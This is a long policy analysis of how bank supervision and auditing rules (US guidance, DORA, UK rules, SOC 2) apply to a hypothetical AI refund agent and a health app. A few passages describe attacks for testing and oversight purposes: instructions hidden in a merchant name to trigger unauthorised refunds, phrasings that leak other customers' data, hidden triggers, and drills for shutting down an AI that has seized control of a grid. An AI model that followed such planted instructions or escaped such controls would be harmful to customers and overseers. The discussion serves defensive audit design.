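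The case for reaching the developer depends on who runs the model. On Bedrock, AWS runs Claude. Anthropic trained the model earlier and for all its customers, which is hard to describe as clerical work for one bank. Examiners would have a better argument on the version of Foundry that Anthropic runs, because Anthropic processes each of the bank's requests there. Even then, the power covers only the performance of the service. Examiners could ask how Anthropic handles the refund requests, but they would have a much weaker claim to its tests of whether Claude helps with biological weapons.

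The agencies cannot examine every company the Act covers. In a joint statement on 11 September 2026, they explained how they will choose among core providers, which run essential systems such as accounts and payments for community banks. The Paypers' *The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC clarify bank core provider oversight* describes three factors: the provider's transparency, contract terms that make it hard for banks to leave, and the provider's investment in technology. A provider that hides security incidents from its customers therefore becomes more likely to face an examination.

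The agencies also warned that they might act directly against a core provider by treating it as an "institution-affiliated party", a legal category that includes a bank's directors and some of its contractors. The refund agent's supplier is not a core provider unless it also runs something like the bank's accounts, and the statement does not extend this approach to AI developers.

The reports from these examinations are confidential, so an outside auditor gains little from the examinations directly. A bank that uses an examined company may be able to read the agencies' report on it. Under the 2026 proposal, the bank could consider the report but would still need to do its own analysis.

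### The gap for credit unions

The NCUA has no equivalent power over suppliers. Congress gave it a temporary one before 2000, when regulators feared widespread computer failures, and let it expire at the end of 2001. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended restoring the power and repeated that recommendation in a May 2025 report on AI in finance.

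If a credit union bought the refund agent, the NCUA could ask the credit union for the contract, test results and records of past refunds. The NCUA would need the supplier's consent to inspect the supplier's instructions at its offices. If the supplier also sold the agent to banks, another agency could examine that service. A supplier that served only credit unions could avoid federal examination of this kind.

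The NCUA joined the September proposal on managing suppliers but not the statement on core providers. Credit unions may therefore get the same guidance as banks on what to ask a supplier, without a supervisor that can check the supplier's answers.

### Contract terms under DORA

The European Union has put many of these contract terms into law through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. DORA covers digital and data services provided through computer systems on an ongoing basis, including a rented AI customer-service agent.

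Every contract for such a service must describe it and state where the supplier will process data. The supplier must return the bank's data if the contract ends or the supplier fails, help the bank during an incident, and cooperate with the bank's supervisors. The bank must keep a register of these contracts, and a supervisor can request the register.

Stricter terms apply if the service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would materially harm the bank's finances, its services or its ability to meet its legal obligations. The supplier must then report developments that could materially affect its performance, and the contract must give the bank an adequate transition period when it leaves. The bank, an auditor it appoints and the bank's supervisor all gain the right to inspect and audit the supplier and to copy important documents.

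DORA lets a bank send an auditor to the operator, which holds the refund agent's instructions and refund permissions, while the Illinois law sends one to the developer. This makes DORA's provision the most useful in any of these regimes for an outside auditor of the agent. If an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers, the parties may agree on another way to provide the same assurance.

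The bank might argue that refunds are not a critical or important function, so the stricter terms would not be mandatory. That argument would be reasonable if employees could take over the work the same day, but harder to defend if the agent handled nearly all customer contact and the bank had closed its call centre.

If the function is critical or important, EU rules from 2025 require the supplier to make sure that its relevant subcontractors give the bank and its supervisors the same audit rights as the supplier does. An auditor could then demand to see the host's evidence even though the bank has no contract with the host. A small supplier may not be able to persuade AWS to sign such terms, but the bank can't waive them just because the negotiations are difficult.

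### Pooled audits and threat-led testing

A host with thousands of financial customers can't easily receive a separate team of auditors from each. Under the EU rules, several banks may send one team to examine the same supplier, sharing the results and splitting the cost. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, made up of European banks and insurers, already audits large cloud companies this way.

A pooled audit suits controls that every customer shares, such as the host's access rules for its own staff, but is less useful for settings that one customer controls. For example, the auditors could find that Bedrock's retention modes work without establishing which mode applies to the bank's traffic. The bank therefore has to check whether the audit covers the services it uses, and add its own tests for anything left out.

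DORA also requires some financial firms, mostly large ones, to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. The bank first commissions research into who might attack it and how. Skilled testers then carry out realistic attacks on the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, and only a small control group at the bank knows about the test. Afterwards, the testers and the bank's defenders review the attacks together, and the bank fixes the weaknesses.

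If the refund agent supports a critical function covered by the test, the supplier may have to take part. The testers could hide instructions in a shop's name, wait for the agent to read the transaction and see whether it pays an unauthorised refund. This is much closer to a real attack than trying a list of forbidden requests. But the test covers the bank's most important functions, so the testers may spend only a few days on the agent every three years.

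Testing a supplier's live systems could disturb its other customers. DORA therefore allows several financial firms to test a supplier together, with the supplier hiring the outside testers and one of the firms directing the work. An auditor should check who set the test's scope, because the supplier has an interest in keeping some systems out of it.

### The companies that the EU oversees directly

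DORA's direct route applies to providers that the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate as critical. The authorities consider how badly a provider's failure would affect the financial system, how many important firms rely on it and how easily those firms could replace it.

In November 2025, the authorities designated the first 19 companies. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM also develop AI models, but they are on the list for the services they sell to financial firms. The authorities update the list every year, so they could add a model developer if enough banks came to depend on its service.

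One of the three authorities leads oversight of each designated company. It can demand documents, carry out investigations and inspect premises. If a company doesn't cooperate, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with €100 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months.

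The authority cannot fine a company for rejecting its recommendations. The company must explain its refusal, and if it gives no adequate explanation, the authority can say so publicly. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. Many banks could not leave AWS quickly, so this threat is probably less credible against the largest hosts.

### The British regime

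The bank in the example is British, so DORA does not apply to it. For material outsourcing, the PRA expects similar contract terms, including access and audit rights for the bank, its auditors and its regulators. It also accepts pooled audits. As under DORA, the bank first has to decide whether the refund agent is important enough for these terms to be expected.

Britain can supervise suppliers directly under its critical third parties regime, whose rules took effect on 1 January 2025. The Treasury may designate a company if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the services the company provides to financial firms. The company must identify what those services depend on, test whether they can survive serious disruption, and report major incidents to the regulators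 and affected firms.

British regulators have stronger powers over a designated company than the EU authorities do, because they can make binding rules for it and order it to act. They can also commission a report from a skilled person. But these powers apply only after the Treasury designates a company. By January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, it had designated none, so neither the hosts nor the AI developers were subject to the regime. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay that month in its report on AI in financial services.

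### Following the refund agent through each regime

The table assumes that the supplier rents Claude through Bedrock and sells the same agent in all three markets.

| Regime | Supplier (operator) | AWS (host) | Anthropic (developer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance | Bank may demand what its contract allows | Bank asks through the supplier | Bank asks through the supplier, which may have only AWS's published information |
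| Bank Service Company Act | Bank's federal supervisor may probably examine the service | Supervisor has a plausible but untested claim | Supervisor has a weak claim |
| US credit unions | Credit union relies on its contract; NCUA needs consent | NCUA needs consent | NCUA needs consent |
| DORA contract terms | Bank, its auditor and its supervisor may inspect if the function is critical or important | Same rights should pass down through the contracts | Rights are doubtful if Anthropic provides no continuing service |
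| DORA oversight | None unless designated | EU authority may demand documents and inspect | None unless designated |
| UK outsourcing rules | Bank and PRA should have access under a material contract | Supplier should secure similar access for them | Access is doubtful, as under DORA |
| UK critical third parties | None unless designated | None unless designated | None unless designated |

Supervisors could reach Anthropic more easily if the supplier moved the agent to the version of Foundry that Anthropic runs. Anthropic would then be providing a continuing service, so a European bank could insist that DORA's audit rights extend to it if the function was critical or important. American examiners would also have a stronger claim. But the agent's model would no longer run on AWS, and Anthropic is not on the EU's first list, so the EU authorities could no longer go directly to the company running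 the model. They could still inspect Microsoft's part of the service.

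## Where do the bank supervisors' tools fail to transfer?

Supervisors' tools work on the refund agent largely because a bank uses it. The bank needs a licence, records every payment and loses money when the agent makes a mistake. Many other companies don't meet these conditions, even if their products run on the same model. The supervisors' testing methods transfer fairly well to those companies, but the legal powers behind the methods do not.

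In a hypothetical comparison, a small company sells a health advice app. Like the bank's supplier, it rents Claude through Bedrock, and it instructs the model to recommend a doctor for anything serious. A user might describe a headache and ask how many painkillers are safe. The app counts as general advice, and no medical regulator examines it. A consumer protection authority could still act if the company lied about its product, but nobody regularly visits the company to read its test reports.

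### Legal reach over the firm

Examiners can read a bank's records because the bank needs the state's permission to operate. The health company doesn't need such permission, so an outside auditor sees only what the company agrees to show.

Supervisors also have less reach within banking when another company holds the evidence. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other financial firms, points out that supervisors' rules often don't apply directly to suppliers in other jurisdictions (GFMA, 2026). It was responding to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial authorities.

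The best reply is that authorities can oversee critical suppliers directly, as they do under DORA. The FSB's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) notes that this oversight can include joint incident exercises with financial firms. This is a good answer for the refund agent wherever the authorities have listed AWS as a critical supplier.

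The health app would benefit only incidentally. If the EU authority persuaded AWS to fix a fault in Bedrock's logging, the app would run on the repaired service too. But the authorities choose which suppliers to oversee based on their importance to finance, so a supplier that mattered only to health apps would never qualify, and covering it would take a new law.

### Seeing how the model works

Bank reviewers normally examine a model's design to judge whether it is sound. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve accepts that a supplier may withhold its code, data and methods, but still wants the bank to validate the product.

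Secrecy is only part of the problem. In one of the FSB's examples, an insurer buys a language model whose developer admits that it doesn't fully understand how the model reaches its answers. A law could make the developer open its files, but the developer still couldn't fully explain those answers.

Benchmarking is the usual substitute. The bank could give 10,000 past refund requests to the agent and to a second agent built on another developer's model, then investigate every disagreement. How well this works depends on whether the two agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each mishandles 2% of requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will mishandle only 0.04% of requests, and the comparison will expose about 98% of the first agent's errors. If they share half their mistakes, the comparison will miss half. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so some shared mistakes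 seem likely.

The health company could do better by paying doctors to write reference answers to a few hundred common questions. This needs no new law and would cost much less than a review of the model's design. But this kind of benchmarking can't rule out a hidden trigger that none of the questions contains.

The FSB calls such substitutes "sub-optimal" and suggests combining several of them, including extra testing before launch, closer human oversight and starting with low-risk uses. In another FSB example, a firm bars an AI agent from financial transactions until reviewers have tried to push it beyond its limits. Under the same rule, the refund agent could only draft refunds for employees to pay until reviewers had tested it this way. The FSB says the firm may decide not to use the model if nothing reduces the risk enough.

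### Outcomes that are frequent and visible

The Basel test of trading models works because every trading day produces a forecast and an actual result. Refunds are almost as easy to check, because the bank has a record of every payment. Customers will complain about refunds that are too small but may not report ones that are too large, so the bank also has to check a sample itself.

Dangerous health advice is much harder to observe. Suppose the app handles 2,000 conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one out of every 100,000. Over 250 days it would do so about five times. If one in 50 of the affected users reported it, the company could expect 0.1 reports. Assuming that reports arrive independently, the chance of receiving at least one is

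1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If the app became twice as dangerous, the chance would rise only to about 18%. The company would therefore learn very little from a year without complaints.

Severe misuse is even harder to measure, because nobody can wait for biological attacks to find out how often a model helps with them. Testers have to send dangerous requests and count the failures instead. They can run this test every night on both products without any new law, but if n independent requests produce no failures, the true failure rate on such requests could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence.

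Near misses can provide more evidence. The FSB describes financial firms sharing them with each other, along with actual incidents. If a filter in the health app catches 99% of dangerous draft answers, the five failures would come with about 495 catches, which is enough to notice a doubling. But the count is only useful if the filter's accuracy stays the same. If the filter gets worse, catches will fall while failures rise, and the app will look safer when judged by its near misses. The company would have to test the filter separately with known dangerous answers.

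Bank supervisors test for rare disasters with the stress test, in which the largest banks must show each year that they could survive a severe recession. Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, proposes a version for AI developers in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need close supervision"). Each developer would have to show that its employees could override or shut down a system that had taken control of, say, a power grid or a payment network. The developer would not see the scenario beforehand.

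Hughes's test seems a sensible adaptation of the bank stress test, which estimates losses from the loans and investments a bank holds. It is closer to a fire drill, though, which can show that staff know how to respond but not how likely a fire is. A developer could run such drills voluntarily, but only a law could make every developer take part.

### A version that stays fixed between validations

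A validation is evidence about the version the bank tested. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that full validation before launch is "nearly impossible" for modern AI tools. Suppliers update frontier models continuously, and users find uses for them that nobody tested.

This claim is too strong for the refund agent. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce the £250 limit, and that software stays the same when the model changes. The bank can test it before launch much as it would test any other payment control. But the bank can't validate once and for all what the agent tells customers.

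The health app has fewer controls of this kind because its product is advice. The company could add a fixed rule that blocks any recommended dose above the one on the packet, but it couldn't write a rule for every way the app might wrongly reassure someone with chest pain.

Keeping the same weights would not solve the problem either. Agents' actions and capabilities can change when they "gain access to new tools or receive new prompts", according to the FSB's final report of 15 October, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Hourly checks of hosts' endpoints have found changes at a rate that, if they occurred at random, would affect roughly a third of endpoints between two annual validations.

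The nightly tests suggested for the refund agent would also work for the health app. The FSB describes large banks that check suppliers' release notes for new AI features they haven't approved, and that require notice of changes in their contracts. The health company can read release notes too, but it probably can't get AWS or Anthropic to agree to a notice clause. A general right to notice would need a new law.

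The FSB's final guidance adds a safeguard that doesn't depend on the version. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The bank has such a trigger at £250. The health company could hand a conversation to a nurse whenever a user mentions an overdose, but it would have to employ the nurse.

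### Harm that falls on the bank or its customers

SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Banks have a good reason to check their models for this risk, because a bad mortgage model costs them money. The guidance did not cover the refund agent, but most of the agent's mistakes would also cost the bank money or harm its customers.

The definition doesn't work when the victims have no connection to the bank. If a fraudster got the refund agent to write convincing scam messages for customers of other banks, the agent's own bank might lose nothing, so a risk assessment based only on that bank's losses could put the cost at zero.

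For the health app, most of the harm would fall on the users. A small company with £50,000 in assets that caused £2 million in injuries could pay for 2.5% of them. Its suppliers might add little. According to another opinion piece in American Banker, AI suppliers' contracts limit their liability to 12 months of fees, which would be £12,000 if the company pays £1,000 a month for the model. Insurance may not cover the rest either, because US insurers have been able to use standard clauses excluding generative AI from general liability policies since 1 January 2026.

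State AI laws don't fill this gap. Illinois's AI safety law covers only very large harm from a single incident, so an app that injured 100 people one at a time would fall outside both that law and the bank supervisors' remit.

A company could instead rate its product by the worst harm it could do to anyone, no matter who bears that harm. The OCC's framework for AI agents already does this in part by considering effects on customers. The health company could start rating its product this way now, but making it do so would require a law.

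It is less clear whether banks' financial buffers have an equivalent in AI. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes adapting regulators' post-2008 buffers and stress tests to risks that build up inside AI developers. The proposal combines a method for calibrating buffers with a reporting pipeline that passes warnings from whoever finds a danger to those who can defend against it. The paper claims only a structural similarity to banking. The buffers seem harder to transfer than the reporting pipeline, because capital can cover a bank's loan losses but can't reverse harms such as deaths.

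The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* makes a similar objection to relying on liability. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards. The piece argues that the state has to act before a catastrophe, with licensing and independent tests.

### Bargaining power over the supplier

An auditor has a contractual right to inspect a supplier only if the customer was able to negotiate one. GFMA told the FSB that financial firms may lack the bargaining power to control risk through contracts with AI providers. GFMA represents some of the largest banks in the world, so the health company presumably has much less bargaining power.

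GFMA also has an interest in lighter duties for its members, and banks have had some success in negotiations. Anthropic developed its scheme for customer-held logs after many regulated firms objected to its 30-day retention rule. But that concession was about the banks' own data, so it doesn't show that banks could get Anthropic's test results for its classifiers.

The threat of changing providers is weak. GFMA notes that major providers often have proprietary filters, audit logs and control interfaces. A firm that switched providers would have to rebuild much of its monitoring, and an auditor would have to retest it.

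Shared audits, which European banks already use for large cloud companies, are a better answer. Health companies could also audit jointly, but they lack audit rights like those DORA gives banks, so AWS could refuse. Compelling it to accept would probably require a law.

Certification is easier to share, because a health company could rely on the same certificate as a bank. The American Bankers Association wants policymakers to encourage voluntary standards and certification throughout the AI supply chain, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). The FSB mentions an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages AI and requires an outside audit. Such a certificate can show that Anthropic has sound procedures, but not that the health app warns people about overdoses.

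Developers' published descriptions of their models have the same weakness. The FSB finds that they may cover how a model was built and what it can do, but not how a financial firm can connect it safely to its own systems. It suggests that banks, authorities and AI providers write versions for the financial sector, and someone would have to do the same for health.

### Findings that others can read

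Bank examination reports can stay confidential because the supervisor can make the bank fix the problems examiners find. Confidentiality may also make bank staff more candid, and it reduces the risk that a critical report will cause a bank run. A confidential audit report on the health company would go only to the company, which could ignore it.

Confidentiality also prevents useful warnings from reaching other companies. Suppose examiners found that a certain phrasing made the refund agent reveal another customer's transactions. The health app runs on the same model, so the same phrasing might make it reveal another user's medical history. The health company and its auditor would probably never hear about the finding.

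Banks also complain about the secrecy. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, argued in 2024 that examiners impose restrictions "outside of public view and any legal oversight". The institute wants fewer restrictions, and outsiders can't easily check its claim because both the findings and the banks' objections are secret.

Published summaries would help with both problems. A summary for the health app could state that the app recommended more than the labelled dose in two of 5,000 test conversations, on a named version between two dates, and that the auditor couldn't see the host's filters. It could leave out the exact wording that caused the failures so that attackers couldn't copy it, but it should describe the type of failure clearly enough for other operators to test for it.

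The health company could publish such a summary today. Bank supervisors could probably publish general lessons from many examinations without naming anyone, but publishing findings about a named bank would require changing the confidentiality rules.

### Power to compel correction

A bank supervisor can order a bank to correct an unsafe practice, but US supervisors have so far mostly asked questions about AI. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts, and haven't required specific practices.

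Even so, the bank knows an order could follow. But if an outside auditor told the health company that its app recommended dangerous doses, the company could leave the app unchanged. A court or consumer authority might step in later, probably after someone had been hurt.

AWS and Anthropic have more immediate power over the app than any public authority, since they can suspend the company's account if it breaks their terms. But they would first have to learn about the problem, and they have little reason to judge the quality of medical advice. Suspension would also remove the good advice along with the bad.

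The health company could give its auditor some power by contract, for example by agreeing in advance to switch off answers about medicines if more than one test in 1,000 failed. This promise would be useful if the company wanted to keep it, but the company could end the contract after a bad result. Only a law could give an auditor or an authority power that the company can't withdraw.

### The case that existing rules are enough

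Many people in finance think new AI rules are mostly unnecessary. In October 2025, the American Bankers Association told the White House that banks already faced rules covering nearly all the risks of AI. GFMA wants firms to manage AI through their existing procedures and add to them only where AI creates a new problem. A separate set of AI rules could duplicate existing work and vary between countries.

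The FSB largely agrees. It tells firms to build on existing rules for managing suppliers and does not want its practices to become an international standard. FSB (2026), the announcement of the consultation, also says the practices were not developed for the recent risks from frontier models, although some would help with them.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, extends the argument beyond finance. He asks who would set the criteria for deciding whether a model is safe enough to help develop its successor. He generally favors governing AI applications in each sector under existing laws, and he discloses that he thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

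The argument is fairly strong for the refund agent. Its likely failures are wrong payments, false statements and leaks of customer data, and banks already have duties covering all of these. But the bankers' association cited model risk management guidance as its example of existing coverage, and six months later the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from it.

Sector supervision of the health app requires an authority that examines such products, and in this example there isn't one. Sector laws are also an awkward way to supervise the developer. If Claude had a hidden flaw, authorities for banking, health and transport would each have to find it through a different product, with only partial access.

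### Supervisors for AI developers

Dario Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent when he proposed embedded evaluators, according to Hughes. Hughes wants Congress to create an AI supervision office whose examiners would work inside each frontier developer and could compel it to correct failings.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision as broad power to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. He argues that supervision suits AI because the most serious risks are still speculative and fixed rules would soon be out of date. Supervisors could begin by reading reports and spreading good practice, then delay a release or revoke a licence if they found a serious danger. They could also see models that a developer uses internally but hasn't released.

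Bank supervisors get their legal authority from licensing. To create similar authority, Wills's scheme would need a new law barring companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accept supervision.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that periodic inspections and standard reports can't keep up with such a complex and fast-moving industry. It treats placing officials in developers' offices as optional and puts more weight on wide access to information, constant monitoring and close knowledge of one company. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) had earlier suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. It proposed close oversight only for frontier developers, with lighter rules for the vast majority of AI systems.

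These proposals would also share the weaknesses of bank supervision. Wills warns that supervisors may become too deferential to companies that can offer them much higher salaries, or may use their discretion arbitrarily. Supervisors' files would attract hackers. Hughes admits that bank supervisors have sometimes spotted a danger without acting effectively, and that political leaders have tried to reduce their work to checklists. He would move lead examiners to another company every three years, while the OCC's limit is five.

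How well supervision has worked in banking is disputed. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) begins with the spring 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, three of the four largest bank failures in US history by nominal assets. All three banks had supervisors, which is a good reason not to treat an examiner's presence as proof of safety. These cases don't show that supervision is useless, since the failures it prevented are hard to count.

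Congress is considering an approach that relies more on private auditors. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026. Large developers would undergo annual audits against their own safety frameworks, much as in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need continuous assessment by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. These organisations would judge whether a framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. The bill also allows emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent.

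According to the newsletter, OpenAI's lobbyists back provisions in the bill, while Rep. Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models because he thinks outside audits are not enough. The newsletter also includes a concern that a shortage of licensed assessors could keep new developers out of the market. This concern seems reasonable, given how few organisations do this work today.

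PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the White House has also considered a regulator for AI safety. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the government and the industry might settle on a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. Such a body might more easily afford experts, but it would need protection from the companies that fund it.

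Supervising the developers would take few people. A team of 12 at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would come to 72 examiners, while the OCC alone reported more than 3,000 in 2024. Both the bank and the health company would benefit from a safer model. But the examiners would examine only the developers, and there are far too many operators for each to have its own team. Sector authorities or private auditors would still have to check the finished products, putting more effort into those that could do the most harm.

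### What transfers and what doesn't

The last column shows whether someone would need a new law to use the tool, or its best substitute, on the health app without the companies' consent or cooperation. Where the entry is "No", the health company can act alone.

| Tool | Does it transfer? | Bank's refund agent | Health app | New law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits that someone can test | Yes | Refund limit in ordinary software | Maximum doses; much of the advice has no clear limit | No |
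| Benchmarking | Yes | Compare with another model and with employees | Compare with doctors' answers | No |
| Validation | With changes | Test before launch, then every night | Same, with doctors checking a sample | No |
| Monitoring of outcomes | With changes | Payment records work well; test for rare misuse | Test requests and near misses replace complaints | No |
| Rating by materiality | With changes | Add harm to people outside the bank | Rate by harm to users and others | To make it compulsory |
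| Checks on suppliers | With changes | Contract terms and pooled audits | Shared certificates; little bargaining power | If the host refuses an audit |
| Stress tests | With changes | Practise switching the agent off | Same; developer runs larger drills | To make developers take part |
| Review of the model's design | No | Benchmarking has to replace much of it | Same | Access needs one, but may not provide an explanation |
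| Confidential findings | No | Work if the supervisor acts on them | Need a published summary | To make publication compulsory |
| Right to inspect records | No | Strong at the bank, weaker at its suppliers | Only with consent | Yes |
| Direct oversight of critical suppliers | No | Possible where authorities have listed the host | Incidental benefit at most | Yes |
| Orders to correct failings | No | Available, though US supervisors face stricter conditions | Host can suspend the account; auditor has only its contract | Yes |

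## How could an audit combine evidence held by several companies?

The bank, its supplier, AWS and Anthropic each hold part of the evidence about the refund agent. Accountants have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because companies pay other firms to run their payrolls, look after their investments and store their data. Their rules are a good starting point, although accountants wrote them for financial records and data security, not AI.

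### One date or a whole period

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a service provider's controls. One report can serve thousands of customers, so they don't each have to send their own auditor. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on one date, and for a Type 2 report, also tests whether they worked over a period. At the refund agent's supplier, a Type 1 auditor would check that the software has a rule sending refunds above £250 to the bank for approval. A Type 2 auditor would also pick refunds above that amount from the period and check for the bank's approval.

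METR, the AI evaluator, has published an audit report on its own testing platform, *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025). The auditor examined the design of the platform's security controls as of 1 August 2025 and signed the report on 16 December. METR disclosed in the report that its main internal service had changed since August, so a reader in December couldn't assume that the whole description was still accurate.

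A Type 2 report is better evidence, but its value depends heavily on the period and subjects it covers. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest one covers the 12 months to 30 June 2026 and every subject except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with proper authorisation. Of the five subjects, that is the closest to the refund limit. Boost.ai, a Norwegian company that sells customer-service agents to banks, announced a Type 2 report without exceptions in *Boost.ai Achieves SOC 2 Type II Certification* (2026). The assessment lasted three months, and the announcement emphasises encryption, access controls and threat detection. A bank could learn from such a report that a supplier protects customer data, but not how often the supplier's agent pays the wrong amount.

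The company under audit also decides which of its systems the report covers and who audits them. *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* warns that auditors who work quickly and keep clients happy win repeat business.

The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). It has also proposed changes to how companies describe their systems, according to O'Bannon's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a certification for AI systems and agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from such systems, Bramwell reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). It combines SOC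 2 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The certification may suit the refund agent better than SOC 2 alone, but the bank would still have to ask whether the auditor tested the refund limit and how the report treats AWS.

### Leaving subcontractors out

An audit of a company that relies on a subcontractor can treat the subcontractor's controls in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the auditor examines the subcontractor's relevant controls as well as the company's own. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves out the subcontractor's controls and says so. In a SOC 2 report, the company's management chooses the method, according to material published by the US Department of Labor (2022).

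METR carved out AWS, which hosts its platform, so its auditor did not evaluate AWS's controls. The auditor's opinion holds only if AWS protects its data centres and destroys old hardware properly. METR reviews AWS's SOC 2 report every year, which is a sensible way to fill the gap. METR also uses services from OpenAI and Hugging Face but lists them as software, not as subcontractors. If the refund agent's supplier listed Claude that way, the bank might learn nothing from the report about Anthropic's controls.

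The inclusive method would be more useful to the bank but is harder to use. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AI 18* ("AI" here means "auditing interpretation") explains why for financial audits. The subcontractor is usually not the auditor's client, so the auditor has to find out whether it will provide evidence and sign a statement about its controls. AWS is unlikely to do either for a small supplier's auditor. Under the same guidance, a company ordinarily has to describe what its subcontractor does but doesn't have to name it, so the bank may have to ask who the host is.

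An audit does not have to carve out any controls. In the AICPA's separate examination of how a company manages cybersecurity risk, management must describe all the controls, including those run by another company. An audit of the refund agent could adopt the same rule, and the auditor could then mark each control as tested or untested.

### A gap between two sound reports

Some controls work only if the customer also applies controls of its own. In financial audits, the PCAOB's *AS 2601* requires the auditor of a service company to list these customer controls, make its opinion conditional on them, and state that it did not test them.

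These conditions can be circular. AWS leaves some filter settings to the operator, so AWS's auditor could assume that customers turn the filters on. The supplier's auditor could assume that AWS filters harmful requests. Both opinions would still be correct if the filters were off, because each depends on a condition that nobody met.

A control that depends on two companies can also fail when both have done what they promised. Suppose the bank extends its £250 limit to a customer's total refunds over 24 hours. Before each refund, the supplier's software reads that total from the bank's ledger, which takes up to a minute to show a new payment. The supplier's auditor tests the software with up-to-date totals and finds that it stops every refund that would exceed the limit. The bank's auditor confirms that payments reach the ledger within a minute. Then a customer requests two £200 refunds a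 few seconds apart, one on her phone and one on her laptop. The software reads a total of zero both times, and she receives £400 without anyone's approval.

Neither auditor made a mistake, because the failure appears only when someone tests the supplier's software and the bank's ledger together, at the speed of real requests.

### Relying on another auditor

Accountants have rules for using each other's work. An auditor whose client relies on a service company can use the report of that company's auditor, but must ask about the other auditor's reputation and decide whether the tests were relevant. The client's auditor may also need to visit the other auditor or review its test plans. Under the PCAOB's rules, the client's auditor remains fully responsible for its own opinion and cannot cite the other report as part of the basis for that opinion.

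A different rule, the PCAOB's *AS 1206*, applies when another firm audits part of the same company, such as a foreign subsidiary. It lets the lead auditor divide responsibility with the other firm if the lead auditor names that firm and discloses how much of the company that firm audited, for example 20% of total assets. The other firm has to confirm in writing that it is independent and licensed. If the lead auditor can't rely on the other firm, it has to do the work itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or withdraw from the audit.

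The most useful part of this rule for AI is that the lead auditor must make sure someone tests how the subsidiary's accounts enter the group's accounts, including transactions between the two. For the refund agent, the equivalent is the handover between the supplier's software and the bank's ledger. One lead auditor should therefore be responsible for testing every handover, even if other auditors examine the companies on either side.

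The rule took effect for audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2024, according to CAQ (2024), a US auditing industry group. Accompanying changes were meant to involve lead auditors more closely in other auditors' work, but such rules don't guarantee good supervision. In *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors*, the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes continuing shortcomings, such as lead auditors using substantial work from affiliated firms that had not registered as the law requires.

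### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines test

Before granting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for managing AI, a certification body checks whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed the risks and effects of its AI systems, chosen controls and reviewed how well they work. If the refund agent's supplier had a certificate, the bank could reasonably expect the supplier to assess the risks before giving the agent a new tool. But the standard sets no maximum failure rate, and the certification body doesn't have to try to talk the agent into an unauthorised refund. The certificate may also cover only part of the supplier's business, so the bank has to check its scope.

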